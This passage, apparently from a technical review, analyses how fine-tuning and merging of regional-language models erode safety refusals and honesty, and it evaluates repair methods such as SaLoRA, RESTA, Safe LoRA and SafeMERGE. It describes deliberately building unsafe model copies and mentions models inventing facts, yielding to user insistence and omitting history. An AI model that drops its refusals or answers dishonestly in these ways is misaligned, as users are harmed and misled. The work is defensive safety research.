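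However, Aya 23 had not been optimised for safety, and training on general data alone cut its harmful answers by about 40 per cent. The study shows that newly taught safety can survive a merge, but not that a well-protected parent model's refusals would. Two papers from 2025 provide more direct evidence. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* reports that Llama 3 models for medicine and finance became substantially safer after merging with a safety-trained model. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* reports that merging a fine-tuned model with its own earlier weights reduced the loss of safety.

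### A Thai model merged with a reasoning model

*Adapting Language-Specific LLMs to a Reasoning Model in One Day* (Pipatanakul, Taveekitworachai and colleagues, 2025) describes a merge that a small regional team could afford. The researchers wanted a Thai model that reasons step by step before answering. Typhoon 2, their own 70-billion-parameter model, wrote good Thai but was weak at mathematics. The Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a Llama model on 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from its R1 model. The resulting Llama model was strong at mathematics but answered properly in Thai only 19 per cent of the time. Both Typhoon 2 and DeepSeek's Llama model descend from the Llama 3.1 family.

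The team first trained an adapter for Typhoon on about 24,000 examples, mostly English reasoning problems, some with questions and solutions translated into Thai. Training took up to 15 hours on four GPUs and cost about US$120. They then merged the result with DeepSeek's model, using DARE followed by a weighted average.

Pipatanakul and colleagues assumed that early and middle layers do most of the understanding and abstract thinking, while late layers turn the result into fluent text. They therefore gave DeepSeek's model a 75 per cent share from the first layer to about layer 53 of 80, then lowered it steadily to 12.5 per cent at the last layer, with Typhoon making up the rest. In the early layers and at the end, DARE kept only 30 per cent of the entries from the model with the smaller share. In an earlier trial, giving Typhoon more weight in the late layers had raised the proportion of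 answers in proper Thai from 59.8 to 87.6 per cent, with little change in mathematics performance.

| Test | Typhoon 2 | Merged model | DeepSeek's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in proper Thai | 98.8 | 96.0 | 19.0 |
| Following instructions in Thai | 81.4 | 75.9 | 74.3 |
| 500 mathematics problems in Thai | 60.9 | 83.5 | 78.7 |
| 30 competition problems in Thai | 3.3 | 46.6 | 40.0 |

The merge combined the two abilities very well, but merging alone was not enough. Without the adapter training beforehand, the average score over all tests fell from 76.5 to 63.9. The method also worked with a 70-billion-parameter SEA-LION v3 in place of Typhoon.

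Pipatanakul and colleagues tested the merged model's instruction following, conversation, language, mathematics, programming and whether it wrote out its reasoning, but they did not test its safety, including whether it refuses harmful requests. There are two reasons to expect that merging changed how it handles such requests. First, its early and middle layers are mostly DeepSeek's. If a model does most of its understanding in these layers, it probably also recognises harmful requests largely there. Second, it begins nearly every answer with reasoning. If Typhoon's refusals depended on opening with an apology, as Qi and colleagues found for older models, this could weaken them. But the reasoning could equally help the model notice that a request is dangerous. Giving all three models a few hundred harmful and harmless prompts in Thai and English would have shown which effect was larger.

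### When a merge should keep refusals

In *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, Song and Zheng (2026) explain why a merge works at all. Models fine-tuned from the same weights usually stay in one "basin", a region in which every point on the straight line between them also has a low loss. Unrelated models don't share such a region, partly because the same function may sit in a different position in each network, so that averaging combines parts that have nothing to do with each other. For two related models, Song and Zheng give a limit on how much worse the average can be:

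loss(average) − ½ [loss(θ_1) + loss(θ_2)] ≤ (L/8) ‖θ_1 − θ_2‖²

The left side compares the merged model's loss with the mean loss of the two models. On the right, ‖θ_1 − θ_2‖ is the distance between their weights, and L is an upper limit on how sharply the loss curves. The formula holds for any smooth loss, so we can apply it to the safety loss.

If both models refuse well and are close together, their average must refuse well too. If one of them complies freely, the mean on the left of the formula is already high, and a short distance between the models does not help. The same reasoning applies to grading in the Gemma study, where only one of the two models could grade, so the formula did not guarantee that the merged model would keep this ability.

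The limit grows with the square of the distance between the models, so doubling the distance makes the limit four times as loose. When two updates are at right angles, the squared distance is the sum of the squares of their lengths. In a merge between a light adapter and a variant with months of continued pretraining, nearly all the distance comes from the continued pretraining. L is unknown for real models, so a developer can use the formula to compare planned merges but not to certify one.

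I therefore expect linear averaging to preserve refusals if all the models have stayed close to the same safety-trained parent and refuse the relevant requests in the relevant languages. The available evidence fits this. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) reports that merged pairs of task models carried out almost none of a set of plainly worded harmful requests. Many developers test refusals only in English, so it is often unknown whether the models also refuse in other languages.

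Merging with a model that was only pretrained violates the first condition. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) describes merges between the pretrained and finished versions of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Scores on a toxic-text test worsened as the pretrained model's share grew, then levelled off near that model's own score. The paper argues that such a merge is always at least as safe as the pretrained model, but the merging arithmetic does not guarantee this.

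TIES and DARE merges call for more caution because the formula covers only plain averages. Yu and colleagues used TIES to merge an instruction-following model and a coding model, which had scored 36.6 and 23.8 on a programming test. The merged model scored zero. A merge can evidently destroy an ability that both models had, and there is no obvious reason refusals would be exempt.

The choice of starting model also matters for these two methods. If a developer calculates the task vectors from the safety-trained parent, the safety update s stays in the starting weights, where trimming and dropping don't affect it, though the new updates can still weaken refusals. If the developer calculates them from the pretrained model, s is part of what the method trims or drops. Pipatanakul and colleagues started from the pretrained Llama 3.1, so DARE also dropped entries from whatever safety updates the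 two models had.

Finally, the updates should be similar in size, or the one that carries the refusals should be larger. A developer can calculate the sizes in minutes before merging. The Gemma result suggests that TIES would mostly keep the language update if it were much larger than the safety update, although Choudhary and colleagues tested only the opposite case, in which the refusal update was larger.

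## Methods that protect or restore safety

A developer can add safety examples to the regional training data, restrict how the weights change during training, or correct the weights afterwards. Only the team that trains a variant can add examples or restrict the changes. A ministry that has downloaded a finished Thai model, for example, can still correct its weights, sometimes without any data. All the methods below target refusals and harmful answers, not honesty.

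### Adding safety examples to the training data

The simplest protection is to mix harmful requests paired with refusals into the regional data and train as usual. With N regional examples and M safety examples, training then lowers

average error = (total error on regional examples + total error on safety examples) / (N + M)

If the regional text makes refusals less likely, the error on the safety examples rises and training moves the weights back. The strength of this correction depends on the share of safety examples, M/(N + M).

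*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) reports that a small set of carefully designed safety examples made instruction-trained models much safer, but that too many examples led to over-refusal.

Mixing safety examples into the training data has little effect if there are too few of them. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on Llama-2-7B-Chat, apparently with the same ten safety examples each time. When these were added to 1,100 training examples, 100 of them deliberately harmful, the model's average harmfulness was 1.32 on a scale of 1 to 5, compared with 2.63 without the safety examples. Adding ten to the 50,098 examples in Alpaca reduced harmfulness only from 2.25 to 2.04. About one example in 5,000 concerned safety in that run, whereas the 3 per cent that the paper cites from earlier work would have meant about 1,500 examples. The Alpaca result is therefore weak evidence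 against mixing.

Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026), in *You Snooze, You Lose*, found a much larger effect. They trained adapters for professional fields such as medicine and law on seven models. Harmful prompts succeeded 69.8 per cent of the time with ordinary adapters and 1.4 per cent when the training data also contained safety examples. But they started from pretrained models, which had no refusal behaviour to lose. Their result shows that a model can learn to refuse while it learns a subject, which is what developers need when they build a regional variant from a pretrained model.

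### Restricting what training can change

Two methods from earlier sections restrict what training can change. Qi and colleagues penalised changes to the first five tokens of an answer, and Yamaguchi and colleagues froze the weights that mattered most for existing abilities. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) frames the general problem as constrained optimisation, where the developer maximises performance on the new task while keeping the rate of harmful answers low.

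SaLoRA builds the restriction into the adapter. Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, give this procedure:

1. Run about 300 harmful prompts with safe answers through the parent and record the output of each layer that will get an adapter.
2. Find the 32 directions in which these outputs are strongest, and put them in the columns of a matrix U.
3. Calculate the safety module C = I − UUᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves everything it multiplies unchanged.
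4. Train the adapter's matrices B and A on the new data, but multiply their output by C, which stays fixed.

Multiplying by C removes the part of the adapter's output that lies in the 32 protected directions. For example, if the only protected direction were (0.6, 0.8) and the adapter's output for some prompt were (1, 2), the part along the protected direction would be (1.32, 1.76), and removing it would leave (−0.32, 0.24). In a layer with 4,096 outputs, the adapter can still change the layer's output in the other 4,064 directions.

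Because the module makes training harder, Li, Si and colleagues choose starting values for B and A that suit the new task, then subtract the effect of those values from the frozen weights so that the variant still starts out identical to its parent. Without this step, SaLoRA did worse than ordinary LoRA on reasoning tasks. Preparing the module and the starting values took about seven minutes, while training on Alpaca took three hours.

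After one epoch of fine-tuning on Alpaca with rank-16 adapters, the share of harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from zero to 23.7 per cent with LoRA and to 3.5 per cent with SaLoRA. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 1.4 per cent to 11.7 per cent with LoRA and to 2.9 per cent with SaLoRA. The test requests came from AdvBench, which also supplied the 300 prompts used by SaLoRA, so the method may protect less well against other kinds of request.

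A later test did little to settle this. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two models on 5,000 Alpaca examples and gave each 100 harmful requests. The three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 refused 82 per cent before training, 95 per cent after LoRA and 99 per cent after SaLoRA. The four-billion-parameter Qwen 3 refused 100, 99 and 99 per cent respectively. The researchers take these results as support for SaLoRA, but ordinary LoRA had done no real damage, so there was almost no loss of safety for SaLoRA to prevent.

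The gap between 95 and 99 per cent is also only four answers. In another of the study's experiments, the same Llama parent refused 74 per cent of 50 AdvBench requests, so its measured refusal rate can change by eight points without any training. Li, Liu and colleagues counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "I cannot", and this test contained only harmful requests, so some of the increase could be over-refusal.

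### Adding a safety vector

RESTA, short for "restoring safety through task arithmetic", works on a finished variant. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, began by making an unsafe copy of the parent, Llama-2-7B-Chat. They trained the parent on English Alpaca, asked it 550 harmful questions and picked 100 that it had answered unsafely. They then trained a fresh copy of the parent on those questions and answers. The safety vector is the difference between the parent and this unsafe copy:

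δ = θ_parent − θ_unsafe

To repair a variant, they add half of the vector to its weights:

θ_repaired = θ_variant + 0.5 δ

Subtracting an unsafe copy from the parent should give a difference that mostly concerns safety, because the copy is still helpful. Subtracting the pretrained model would be easier, but that difference would also contain what the parent learned about being helpful.

RESTA adds the same vector whether or not the variant has moved in the unsafe direction. Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the parent and 0.44 in the unsafe copy, so the vector's entry is +0.06, and suppose the repair adds half the vector. If adaptation has lowered the weight to 0.47, the repair returns it to 0.50. If adaptation has raised it to 0.53, the repair moves it to 0.56, further from the parent.

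Bhardwaj and colleagues trained variants on Chinese, Hindi and English versions of Alpaca and on code and mathematics. The Chinese and Hindi training sets also contained an equal amount of English. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers to the 550 questions in English. The parent's rate was 2.2%.

| Trained on | Adapter | Adapter with RESTA | All weights | All weights with RESTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
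| Chinese | 36.0 | 15.0 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| Hindi | 21.2 | 6.2 | 8.0 | 1.3 |
| English | 33.2 | 13.5 | 34.0 | 9.4 |
| Average of all five | 33.6 | 13.2 | 22.2 | 4.7 |

RESTA lowered the average from 33.57 to 13.22 per cent for adapters and from 22.16 to 4.68 per cent after full fine-tuning. This test included the questions used to make the vector, but the adapters also improved on three other sets of English questions. The average on the hardest of these fell from 29.7 to 10.3 per cent.

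For regional variants, it matters more what happens when people ask in another language. Bhardwaj and colleagues also translated the 550 questions into Vietnamese and Chinese, with these results for adapters:

| Questions in | Trained on | Parent | Adapter | Adapter with RESTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | Chinese | 10.2 | 53.4 | 25.3 |
| Vietnamese | English | 10.2 | 53.8 | 29.5 |
| Chinese | Chinese | 15.3 | 55.7 | 38.9 |
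| Chinese | English | 15.3 | 54.6 | 36.7 |

A safety vector made from English examples helps in other languages, but not enough. For the variant trained on Chinese, RESTA reversed 62 per cent of the increase in unsafe answers to English questions and 65 per cent for Vietnamese, but only 42 per cent for Chinese. The repaired model still answered more than a third of the Chinese questions unsafely. A vector made from Chinese examples might work better, but Bhardwaj and colleagues did not try one. They also did not ask any questions in Hindi.

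In the variant fully fine-tuned on Chinese, RESTA lowered the rate for Vietnamese questions from 39.8 to 21.8 per cent. The figures after RESTA for Chinese questions are identical to the Vietnamese adapter figures in the table above, which looks like a copying error.

The repair reduced task performance only slightly in these experiments. On a Hindi test of whether one sentence follows from another, the adapter's score fell from 41.5 to 40.6, still well above the parent model's 35.6. Other researchers have since measured much larger losses.

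### Keeping only updates that resemble safety training

Safe LoRA needs no examples at all. For each matrix that has an adapter, Hsu and colleagues subtract the pretrained model's weights from the parent's:

V = W_parent − W_pretrained

They treat V as a record of the directions in which safety training moved the weights, although it also reflects the rest of the parent's instruction training. From V they calculate

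C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. They then compare the adapter's update ΔW with CΔW. If the cosine similarity of the two is below a threshold τ, they replace ΔW with CΔW, and otherwise they leave it alone. (The cosine similarity is 1 for updates that point the same way and 0 for updates at right angles.)

Suppose V has 0.4 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then C has about 0.39 and 0.024 on its diagonal. Multiplying an update of (1, 4) by C gives about (0.39, 0.10), which has a cosine similarity of 0.47 with the original. Safe LoRA would replace the original update with the new one if the threshold were 0.5, but not if it were 0.35.

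The replacement in this example is only a tenth as long as the original update. Hsu and colleagues describe the step as a projection onto a safety subspace, but a true projection would keep the part of the update inside the subspace at full length. They also tried an exact projection, V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. The matrices they adapted in Llama 2 are square, and for a square matrix this formula either changes nothing or is undefined, so the good results they report for it may come from rounding in the calculation.

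Because C shrinks updates so much when V is small, Safe LoRA may work mainly by switching off the adapter in the layers it corrects. In an experiment that supports this, Hsu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, which raised its harmfulness score to 4.66, and then corrected every layer. This had almost the same effect as deleting the adapter would have had. The corrected model nearly matched the parent in harmfulness (1.055 against 1.058), in the share of harmful requests it did not refuse (3.03 per cent for both) and in the quality of its ordinary answers (6.34 against 6.31 out of 10).

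Correcting every layer could remove the new language a regional developer has added. Safe LoRA's threshold is meant to prevent this by limiting which layers are corrected. For a model trained on dialogue summaries mixed with harmful examples, a threshold of 0.35 selected seven of the 64 adapted matrices for correction. Harmfulness fell from 2.63 to 1.30, and the summaries scored 49.8 instead of 50.7. Llama 3 needed corrections to about 35 per cent of its layers. After ordinary training on Alpaca, Safe LoRA lowered Llama 2's harmfulness from 2.25 to 1.09.

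### Merging only the layers that drifted

SafeMERGE, by Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), uses the same V, C and cosine similarity to decide which layers to change. But where Safe LoRA shrinks the update, SafeMERGE blends it with the update from a second adapter, trained only on harmful requests with safe answers:

ΔW_merged = α ΔW_variant + (1 − α) ΔW_safe

The second adapter needs 100 to 2,500 examples, and a developer can reuse it for any variant of the same parent model. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) also trains refusals in a separate adapter. SafeMERGE worked best with thresholds between 0.65 and 0.75, at which it changed about 30 layers in each model. Plain linear merging worked as well as DARE, while TIES failed on most models.

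Djuhera and colleagues compared several methods on models trained to solve GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy on these problems and the share of harmful answers to one set of harmful requests, both in per cent. SEA-LION v3 is built on Llama 3.1, and SeaLLM 3 is built on Qwen 2.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | Harmful | Qwen 2 7B: accuracy | Harmful | Qwen 2.5 7B: accuracy | Harmful |
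|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 73.8 | 11.3 | 58.4 | 18.2 | 54.6 | 14.2 |
| LoRA | 78.2 | 28.3 | 70.1 | 25.3 | 77.0 | 22.1 |
| Safety examples added | 77.4 | 12.5 | 72.7 | 13.7 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| RESTA | 74.2 | 11.9 | 60.7 | 18.8 | 56.3 | 18.3 |
| Safe LoRA | 77.9 | 15.1 | 74.4 | 22.3 | 78.1 | 19.4 |
| SafeMERGE | 78.5 | 8.8 | 72.9 | 8.2 | 78.4 | 10.1 |

SafeMERGE did best on safety and lost no accuracy, though its developers ran the comparison. The main results also don't cover harmless requests that sound dangerous, so a model could have reached 8.2 per cent partly by refusing too many requests.

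Adding safety examples ranked second for safety on both Qwen models and was close to RESTA on Llama. It needs no special software, so it is the obvious first choice for a team that controls its own training. But on Llama 2 trained with biomedical questions, it lowered harmful answers only from 12.5 to 12.2 per cent.

RESTA removed most of what the models had learned. Qwen 2.5 gained 22.4 points from training but kept only 1.7 of them after RESTA. Bhardwaj and colleagues may have seen smaller losses because their variants had gained only four to six points on most tests.

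### What the 2026 methods add

*CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) replaces the threshold with gradual shrinking. It uses V to find the main directions of safety training on the input and output sides of a matrix, then splits the adapter's update into four parts according to whether it matches those directions on each side. It keeps the part that matches on both sides and multiplies each of the others by 1/(1 + λ), where λ is roughly the squared size of that part divided by the squared size of the matching part. A part with four times the squared size of the matching part would therefore shrink to about a fifth of its original size.

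They tested it after training with 5 per cent deliberately unsafe examples, a harsher condition than ordinary regional adaptation. The three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 failed to refuse 60.6 per cent of harmful requests with LoRA and 1.7 per cent with this method, while its instruction-following score fell from 83.0 to 79.2. RESTA lowered that score to 66.5, below the parent model's 73.6.

Their comparison also shows that an older repair method can work on one base model and fail on another. Safe LoRA lowered the rate from 48.9 to 4.0 per cent in the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3, but left Llama at 62.1 per cent, slightly worse than no repair. SaLoRA lowered Llama's rate to 40.6 per cent but raised Gemma's to 54.6 per cent.

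Arazzi and colleagues address adapters that someone else trained on a pretrained model, when there is no safe parent model to revert to. They trained pairs of adapters, one with safety examples and one without, then trained a neural network to convert the weights of the unsafe adapter into those of the safe one. On new adapters, the network reduced the success rate of harmful prompts from about 70 to 13 per cent and preserved about 88 per cent of the specialist knowledge. Each parent model needs its own network.

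They also found that the corrections for a medical adapter and a legal one were nearly perpendicular, and concluded that no single safety vector can repair every adapter. Vectors with millions of entries are usually nearly perpendicular anyway, so this alone doesn't prove that the corrections do different things. But it is a reason not to assume that a vector that repairs a Thai variant will also repair one trained on Thai law.

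### An independent test of Safe LoRA

Researchers who propose these methods usually choose which rivals to test them against. The study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues at the National Research Council Canada is useful because they had no method of their own to promote. They compared LoRA with Safe LoRA on four models and four tasks whose answers a program can check. They used Meta's Llama Guard 3 to judge responses to 1,840 harmful requests.

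For each model and task, they trained adapters with four settings and saved a version after each of five passes. They report the most accurate version for LoRA, and both the safest and the most accurate for Safe LoRA. The table shows accuracy, then the percentage of harmful answers, for the two tasks that require written reasoning.

| Task | Version | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 4B | Qwen 3 8B |
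|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Parent | 9.7 / 9.4 | 45.9 / 5.1 | 57.7 / 27.0 | 44.4 / 6.8 |
| | LoRA | 35.8 / 11.2 | 68.5 / 6.9 | 72.8 / 8.5 | 76.8 / 7.0 |
| | Safe LoRA, safest | 31.1 / 5.7 | 49.7 / 2.5 | 78.1 / 6.6 | 71.0 / 5.1 |
| | Safe LoRA, most accurate | 32.7 / 7.2 | 67.8 / 3.2 | 79.1 / 6.9 | 81.6 / 5.9 |
| Science questions | Parent | 26.1 / 9.4 | 48.1 / 5.1 | 29.5 / 27.0 | 23.7 / 6.8 |
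| | LoRA | 55.4 / 10.8 | 74.1 / 3.6 | 75.3 / 14.2 | 77.7 / 5.7 |
| | Safe LoRA, safest | 46.3 / 6.0 | 67.7 / 3.3 | 76.8 / 8.3 | 67.8 / 6.6 |
| | Safe LoRA, most accurate | 47.4 / 8.3 | 69.9 / 6.7 | 76.8 / 8.3 | 75.9 / 9.7 |

Accuracy fell most for the eight-billion-parameter Llama on GSM8K, from 68.46 per cent with LoRA to 49.73 per cent in the safest version, which was barely better than the parent. But the most accurate Safe LoRA version lost less than a point and gave harmful answers only slightly more often (3.2 against 2.5 per cent). A developer who measured both accuracy and safety before choosing a version could therefore have avoided most of the loss.

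Safe LoRA made the eight-billion-parameter Qwen less safe when the model was trained on science questions. Harmful answers rose from 5.71 per cent with plain LoRA to 6.57 per cent in the safest Safe LoRA version and 9.74 per cent in the most accurate one, and accuracy fell as well. On the same task, the larger Llama's most accurate Safe LoRA version gave 6.7 per cent harmful answers, compared with 3.6 per cent for plain LoRA. But on GSM8K, Safe LoRA improved both safety and accuracy for the smaller Qwen.

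The way the versions were chosen favours Safe LoRA. Vishnubhotla and colleagues chose its safest version by the same harmfulness score that they report, but chose the LoRA version by accuracy alone. Picking the safest of 20 versions lowers the score even if the method does nothing, and an earlier or later LoRA version might have been just as safe. Even with this advantage, the safest Safe LoRA version of Qwen was less safe than the LoRA version.

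The other two tasks require a single letter or a yes or no. The largest improvement in the study was on multiple-choice science, where harmful answers from the smaller Qwen fell from 48.7 to 4.5 per cent. Much of this drop probably came from Safe LoRA helping the model to write sentences again rather than from a gain in safety, since the judge often labelled meaningless one-letter answers unsafe. On the yes-or-no task, the safest versions improved safety by 0.6 to 4.4 points and lost at most about two points of accuracy.

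### Choosing a method for a regional variant

The methods a team can use depend mostly on its resources. Every method requires access to the variant's weights or training process, so none will help a customer who can only send prompts to a company's model.

| Method | Needs the pretrained weights | Needs safety data | Needs control of the training | Languages of the safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
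| Adding safety examples | no | yes | yes | several, including Hindi and Arabic |
| SaLoRA | no | about 300 harmful prompts with safe answers | yes | English |
| RESTA | no | about 100 harmful questions with unsafe answers | no | English, Chinese, Vietnamese |
| Safe LoRA | yes | no | no | English |
| SafeMERGE | yes | 100 to 2,500 examples | no | English |
| CSULoRA | yes | no | no | English |

Aakanksha and colleagues ran the Hindi and Arabic tests. Azmi and colleagues showed that safety examples can also help after adaptation, by using Indonesian examples to repair Sailor2's safety behaviour.

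A developer who doesn't have the pretrained weights can use Safe LoRA by training an unsafe copy of the parent, as RESTA does. Hsu and colleagues found that this gave almost the same results. Safe LoRA requires no safety data to run, but a developer needs harmful requests to choose the threshold. Hsu and colleagues used 0.35 for one Llama 2 variant, while the released software uses 0.5 by default. When Marchenko Breneur and colleagues tried 0.35 on newer models, that threshold selected so few parts of the adapter that the result hardly differed from plain LoRA.

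The corrections also assume the variant is still close to its parent. All the experiments above used adapters or fairly short fine-tuning runs, with at most about 100,000 examples in the RESTA study. After continued pretraining as long as SEA-LION's, a new round of safety training in the regional language is probably the better option.

For smaller adaptations, a developer could calculate SaLoRA's protected directions or RESTA's vector from prompts in the regional language. This would be easy to try because both methods need only a few hundred examples, and RESTA's weak results in Chinese suggest that regional-language prompts may be necessary. English tests would not show whether it had worked, because a variant can become more compliant in its new language alone, as the larger Gemma did in Portuguese.

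## Whether adapted and merged models stay honest

A variant that refuses every request for a bomb recipe can still be dishonest, and none of the repairs above aims to prevent that. Suppose someone asks an Estonian variant when a village school opened. It may invent a year instead of expressing uncertainty. If the user insists on a different year, it may agree just because they insisted. It may also leave a deportation out of the village's history because the authorities would rather not mention it. A test for invented facts won't usually detect the other two failures, so a developer has to test for each separately.

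### Admitting ignorance after fine-tuning

In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) divide honesty into recognising what one doesn't know and saying so. They trained the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct on HotpotQA, a collection of factual questions, once with an adapter and once by updating all the weights. They then tested it on FalseQA, a set of questions with false premises, such as when Estonia's last emperor abdicated. The model had become much worse at admitting that it couldn't answer. This is probably because every HotpotQA question comes with an answer, so the model learns to always give one.

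Shi and colleagues argue that the model could still detect unanswerable questions but no longer flagged them in its replies. When they trained it further on examples where the right reply is sometimes "I don't know", much of the lost honesty returned within 60 training steps. They also used probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. At every layer, a probe could tell answerable FalseQA questions from unanswerable ones. Probes trained on the parent's activations also worked on the fine-tuned model without retraining, so fine-tuning had barely changed the signal the probes detect.

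The probes are good evidence that the information is still in the activations, but they don't show that the parent model used it when it admitted ignorance. A false premise also differs from a missing fact. A probe might pick up something odd in the question about the emperor, but a question about when a village school opened contains nothing odd to detect.

The evidence from retraining depends on how one scores honesty. Shi and colleagues mainly use F1, which combines precision (P), the share of "don't know" replies that went to unanswerable questions, and recall (R), the share of unanswerable questions that got such a reply.

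F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If half the questions are unanswerable, a model that always outputs "I don't know" has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 67 per cent. Shi and colleagues therefore also report a refusal gap, the "don't know" rate on unanswerable questions minus the rate on answerable ones, which would be zero for that model. The table gives averages over five honesty tests for the model trained on HotpotQA, along with its accuracy on HotpotQA.

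| Version | F1 | Refusal gap | HotpotQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA training only | 52.0 | 31.1 | 30.7 |
| "Don't know" examples mixed into that training | 63.7 | 5.7 | 29.2 |
| "Don't know" training afterwards | 70.6 | 33.4 | 27.1 |
| Preference training afterwards | 71.5 | 37.4 | 29.0 |
| Neuron restoration | 72.8 | 42.6 | 30.3 |

Further "don't know" training raised F1 by almost 19 points but widened the gap by only about two. Most of the apparent recovery therefore came from the model saying "I don't know" more often in general, including to questions that have an answer. On FalseQA, where the probes had worked so well, the gap shrank from 23.3 to 20.9 points. Mixing the examples into the original training did worst, with a gap of less than six points. Adding safety examples to the training data was a good first choice for protecting refusals, but the same method can make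 a model useless if it teaches the model to say "I don't know" to everything.

### Restoring selected neurons

The last row of the table is the repair that Shi and colleagues propose. It returns part of the network to its earlier weights:

1. Score each neuron (here, one row of a weight matrix) on 128 honesty examples and on 128 examples of the new task. The score s is the average squared gradient, which is high if small changes to the neuron strongly affect the loss.
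2. Rank the neurons in each layer by s_honesty × log(s_honesty / s_task) and keep the top half.
3. Find the 40 per cent of layers in which fine-tuning changed these neurons most, relative to their size.
4. Return the selected neurons in those layers, about a fifth of the weights, to their values before fine-tuning.
5. Adjust the restored weights so that each layer's output on the honesty examples stays close to the parent's, even though the other neurons keep their new values.

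With natural logarithms, a neuron that scores 4 for honesty and 1 for the task gets a priority of about 5.5. A neuron that scores 4 for both gets a priority of zero, so the method would probably leave it unchanged to protect the new skill.

The method increased the refusal gap on four of the five honesty tests, but on FalseQA the gap fell to 17.6 points. It took about four minutes, compared with nine for the fastest retraining method, but that difference is too small to be a good reason to choose it. Its advantage is that it needs only 256 examples and kept nearly all of the accuracy on HotpotQA.

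Shi and colleagues write that their method recovers 33.25 per cent of the lost honesty. The main text doesn't explain this figure, and the main results omit the scores from before fine-tuning, which are needed to calculate the loss. The researchers ran the same comparison after training on medical questions. Across the two training sets, F1 was on average about 34 per cent higher after the repair than before it. The 33.25 per cent may be this kind of improvement, in which case it doesn't mean that two thirds of the damage remained.

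It is also doubtful that the selected neurons are specially responsible for honesty. Restoring randomly chosen neurons and then making the same adjustment achieved about two thirds of the improvement in F1 and about half of that in the gap. Without the adjustment, restoring random neurons achieved only about a tenth of the F1 improvement. The adjustment, which uses the honesty examples, therefore probably accounts for much of the improvement.

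The study makes it plausible that short fine-tuning damages a model's ability to admit ignorance more than its ability to recognise it. This is less convincing for a variant with months of continued pretraining, which teaches the model new facts and may overwrite old ones. A signal of ignorance that was accurate in the parent could therefore be wrong in the variant. Shi and colleagues trained only on question-answering data, in models of seven and eight billion parameters. The multilingual adapter studies by Hawkins, Upadhayay, Bhardwaj and their colleagues tested refusals and harmful answers. None of this work measured whether a regional adapter admits ignorance.

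### Merging models trained for different aims

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested whether merging preserves honesty in *Mix Data or Merge Models? Balancing the Helpfulness, Honesty, and Harmlessness*, which shares its main title with the Cohere study of safety merges. They started from the finished Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B and trained copies of each on preference data for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness or a pair of these aims. They then merged each model's five copies using 12 existing methods. For comparison, they trained single models on all the data, using three methods to choose the data mixture.

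Yang and colleagues also proposed a merging method, RESM. It splits each task vector into its main directions, weights each model by how many unusually large changes it made in a layer, and varies by layer how many directions it keeps. They report that RESM beat data mixing by 2 to 5 per cent and other merging methods by 1 to 3 per cent. These figures are based on the average relative gain over the parent model in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

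Their honesty score comes from a single test, HaluEval-Wild, which checks for hallucinations (invented content). It doesn't measure whether a model flatters users or leaves out facts. The harmlessness score is the average of a safety test and a test of whether the model avoids needless refusals. The table lists these two results separately, and higher is better in every column.

| Version | Llama: honesty | Safety | Avoids needless refusals | Mistral: honesty | Safety | Avoids needless refusals |
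|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 53.5 | 91.2 | 27.0 | 62.2 | 78.1 | 74.7 |
| Honesty data only | 54.7 | 92.2 | 22.0 | 65.2 | 84.0 | 60.8 |
| Harmlessness data only | 53.3 | 92.4 | 27.9 | 59.0 | 85.4 | 69.5 |
| Best data mixture | 55.6 | 92.1 | 50.1 | 62.1 | 81.9 | 75.3 |
| Linear average | 57.8 | 91.7 | 41.5 | 60.6 | 81.5 | 72.9 |
| TIES | 54.3 | 89.1 | 29.1 | 58.7 | 82.2 | 81.1 |
| RESM | 58.2 | 89.9 | 69.3 | 61.5 | 84.3 | 80.3 |

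Yang and colleagues conclude that honesty training and harmlessness training weaken each other. Both models' safety scores rose after honesty training, so it didn't make them more willing to help with harm. It lowered the combined score by making them refuse more harmless requests. Harmlessness training lowered Mistral's honesty score by about three points, but the change in Llama's was too small to mean anything. Helpfulness training benefited all three aims on Llama but lowered Mistral's honesty score from 62.2 to 60.6, although Yang and colleagues write that it benefits all three.

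Little of the headline gain comes from honesty either. On Llama, RESM improved on the parent by 14.97 per cent, compared with 10.16 per cent for the best mixture. About three quarters of RESM's gain came from the harmlessness score, and all of that came from fewer needless refusals, since safety fell slightly.

The effect of merging on honesty depends on the parent model. Nearly every merge made Llama more honest, and the plain average scored higher than any of the five models that went into it. Every merge made Mistral less honest, with scores from 56.1 to 61.8, while all three data mixtures stayed within about 0.2 points of the parent. One of the Mistral copies, trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness, had already dropped to 50.6, so the merges drew on a model that was already less honest than the parent. A developer merging a Thai model with a reasoning model should therefore first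 test both models' honesty as well as their refusals.

### Telling users what they want to hear

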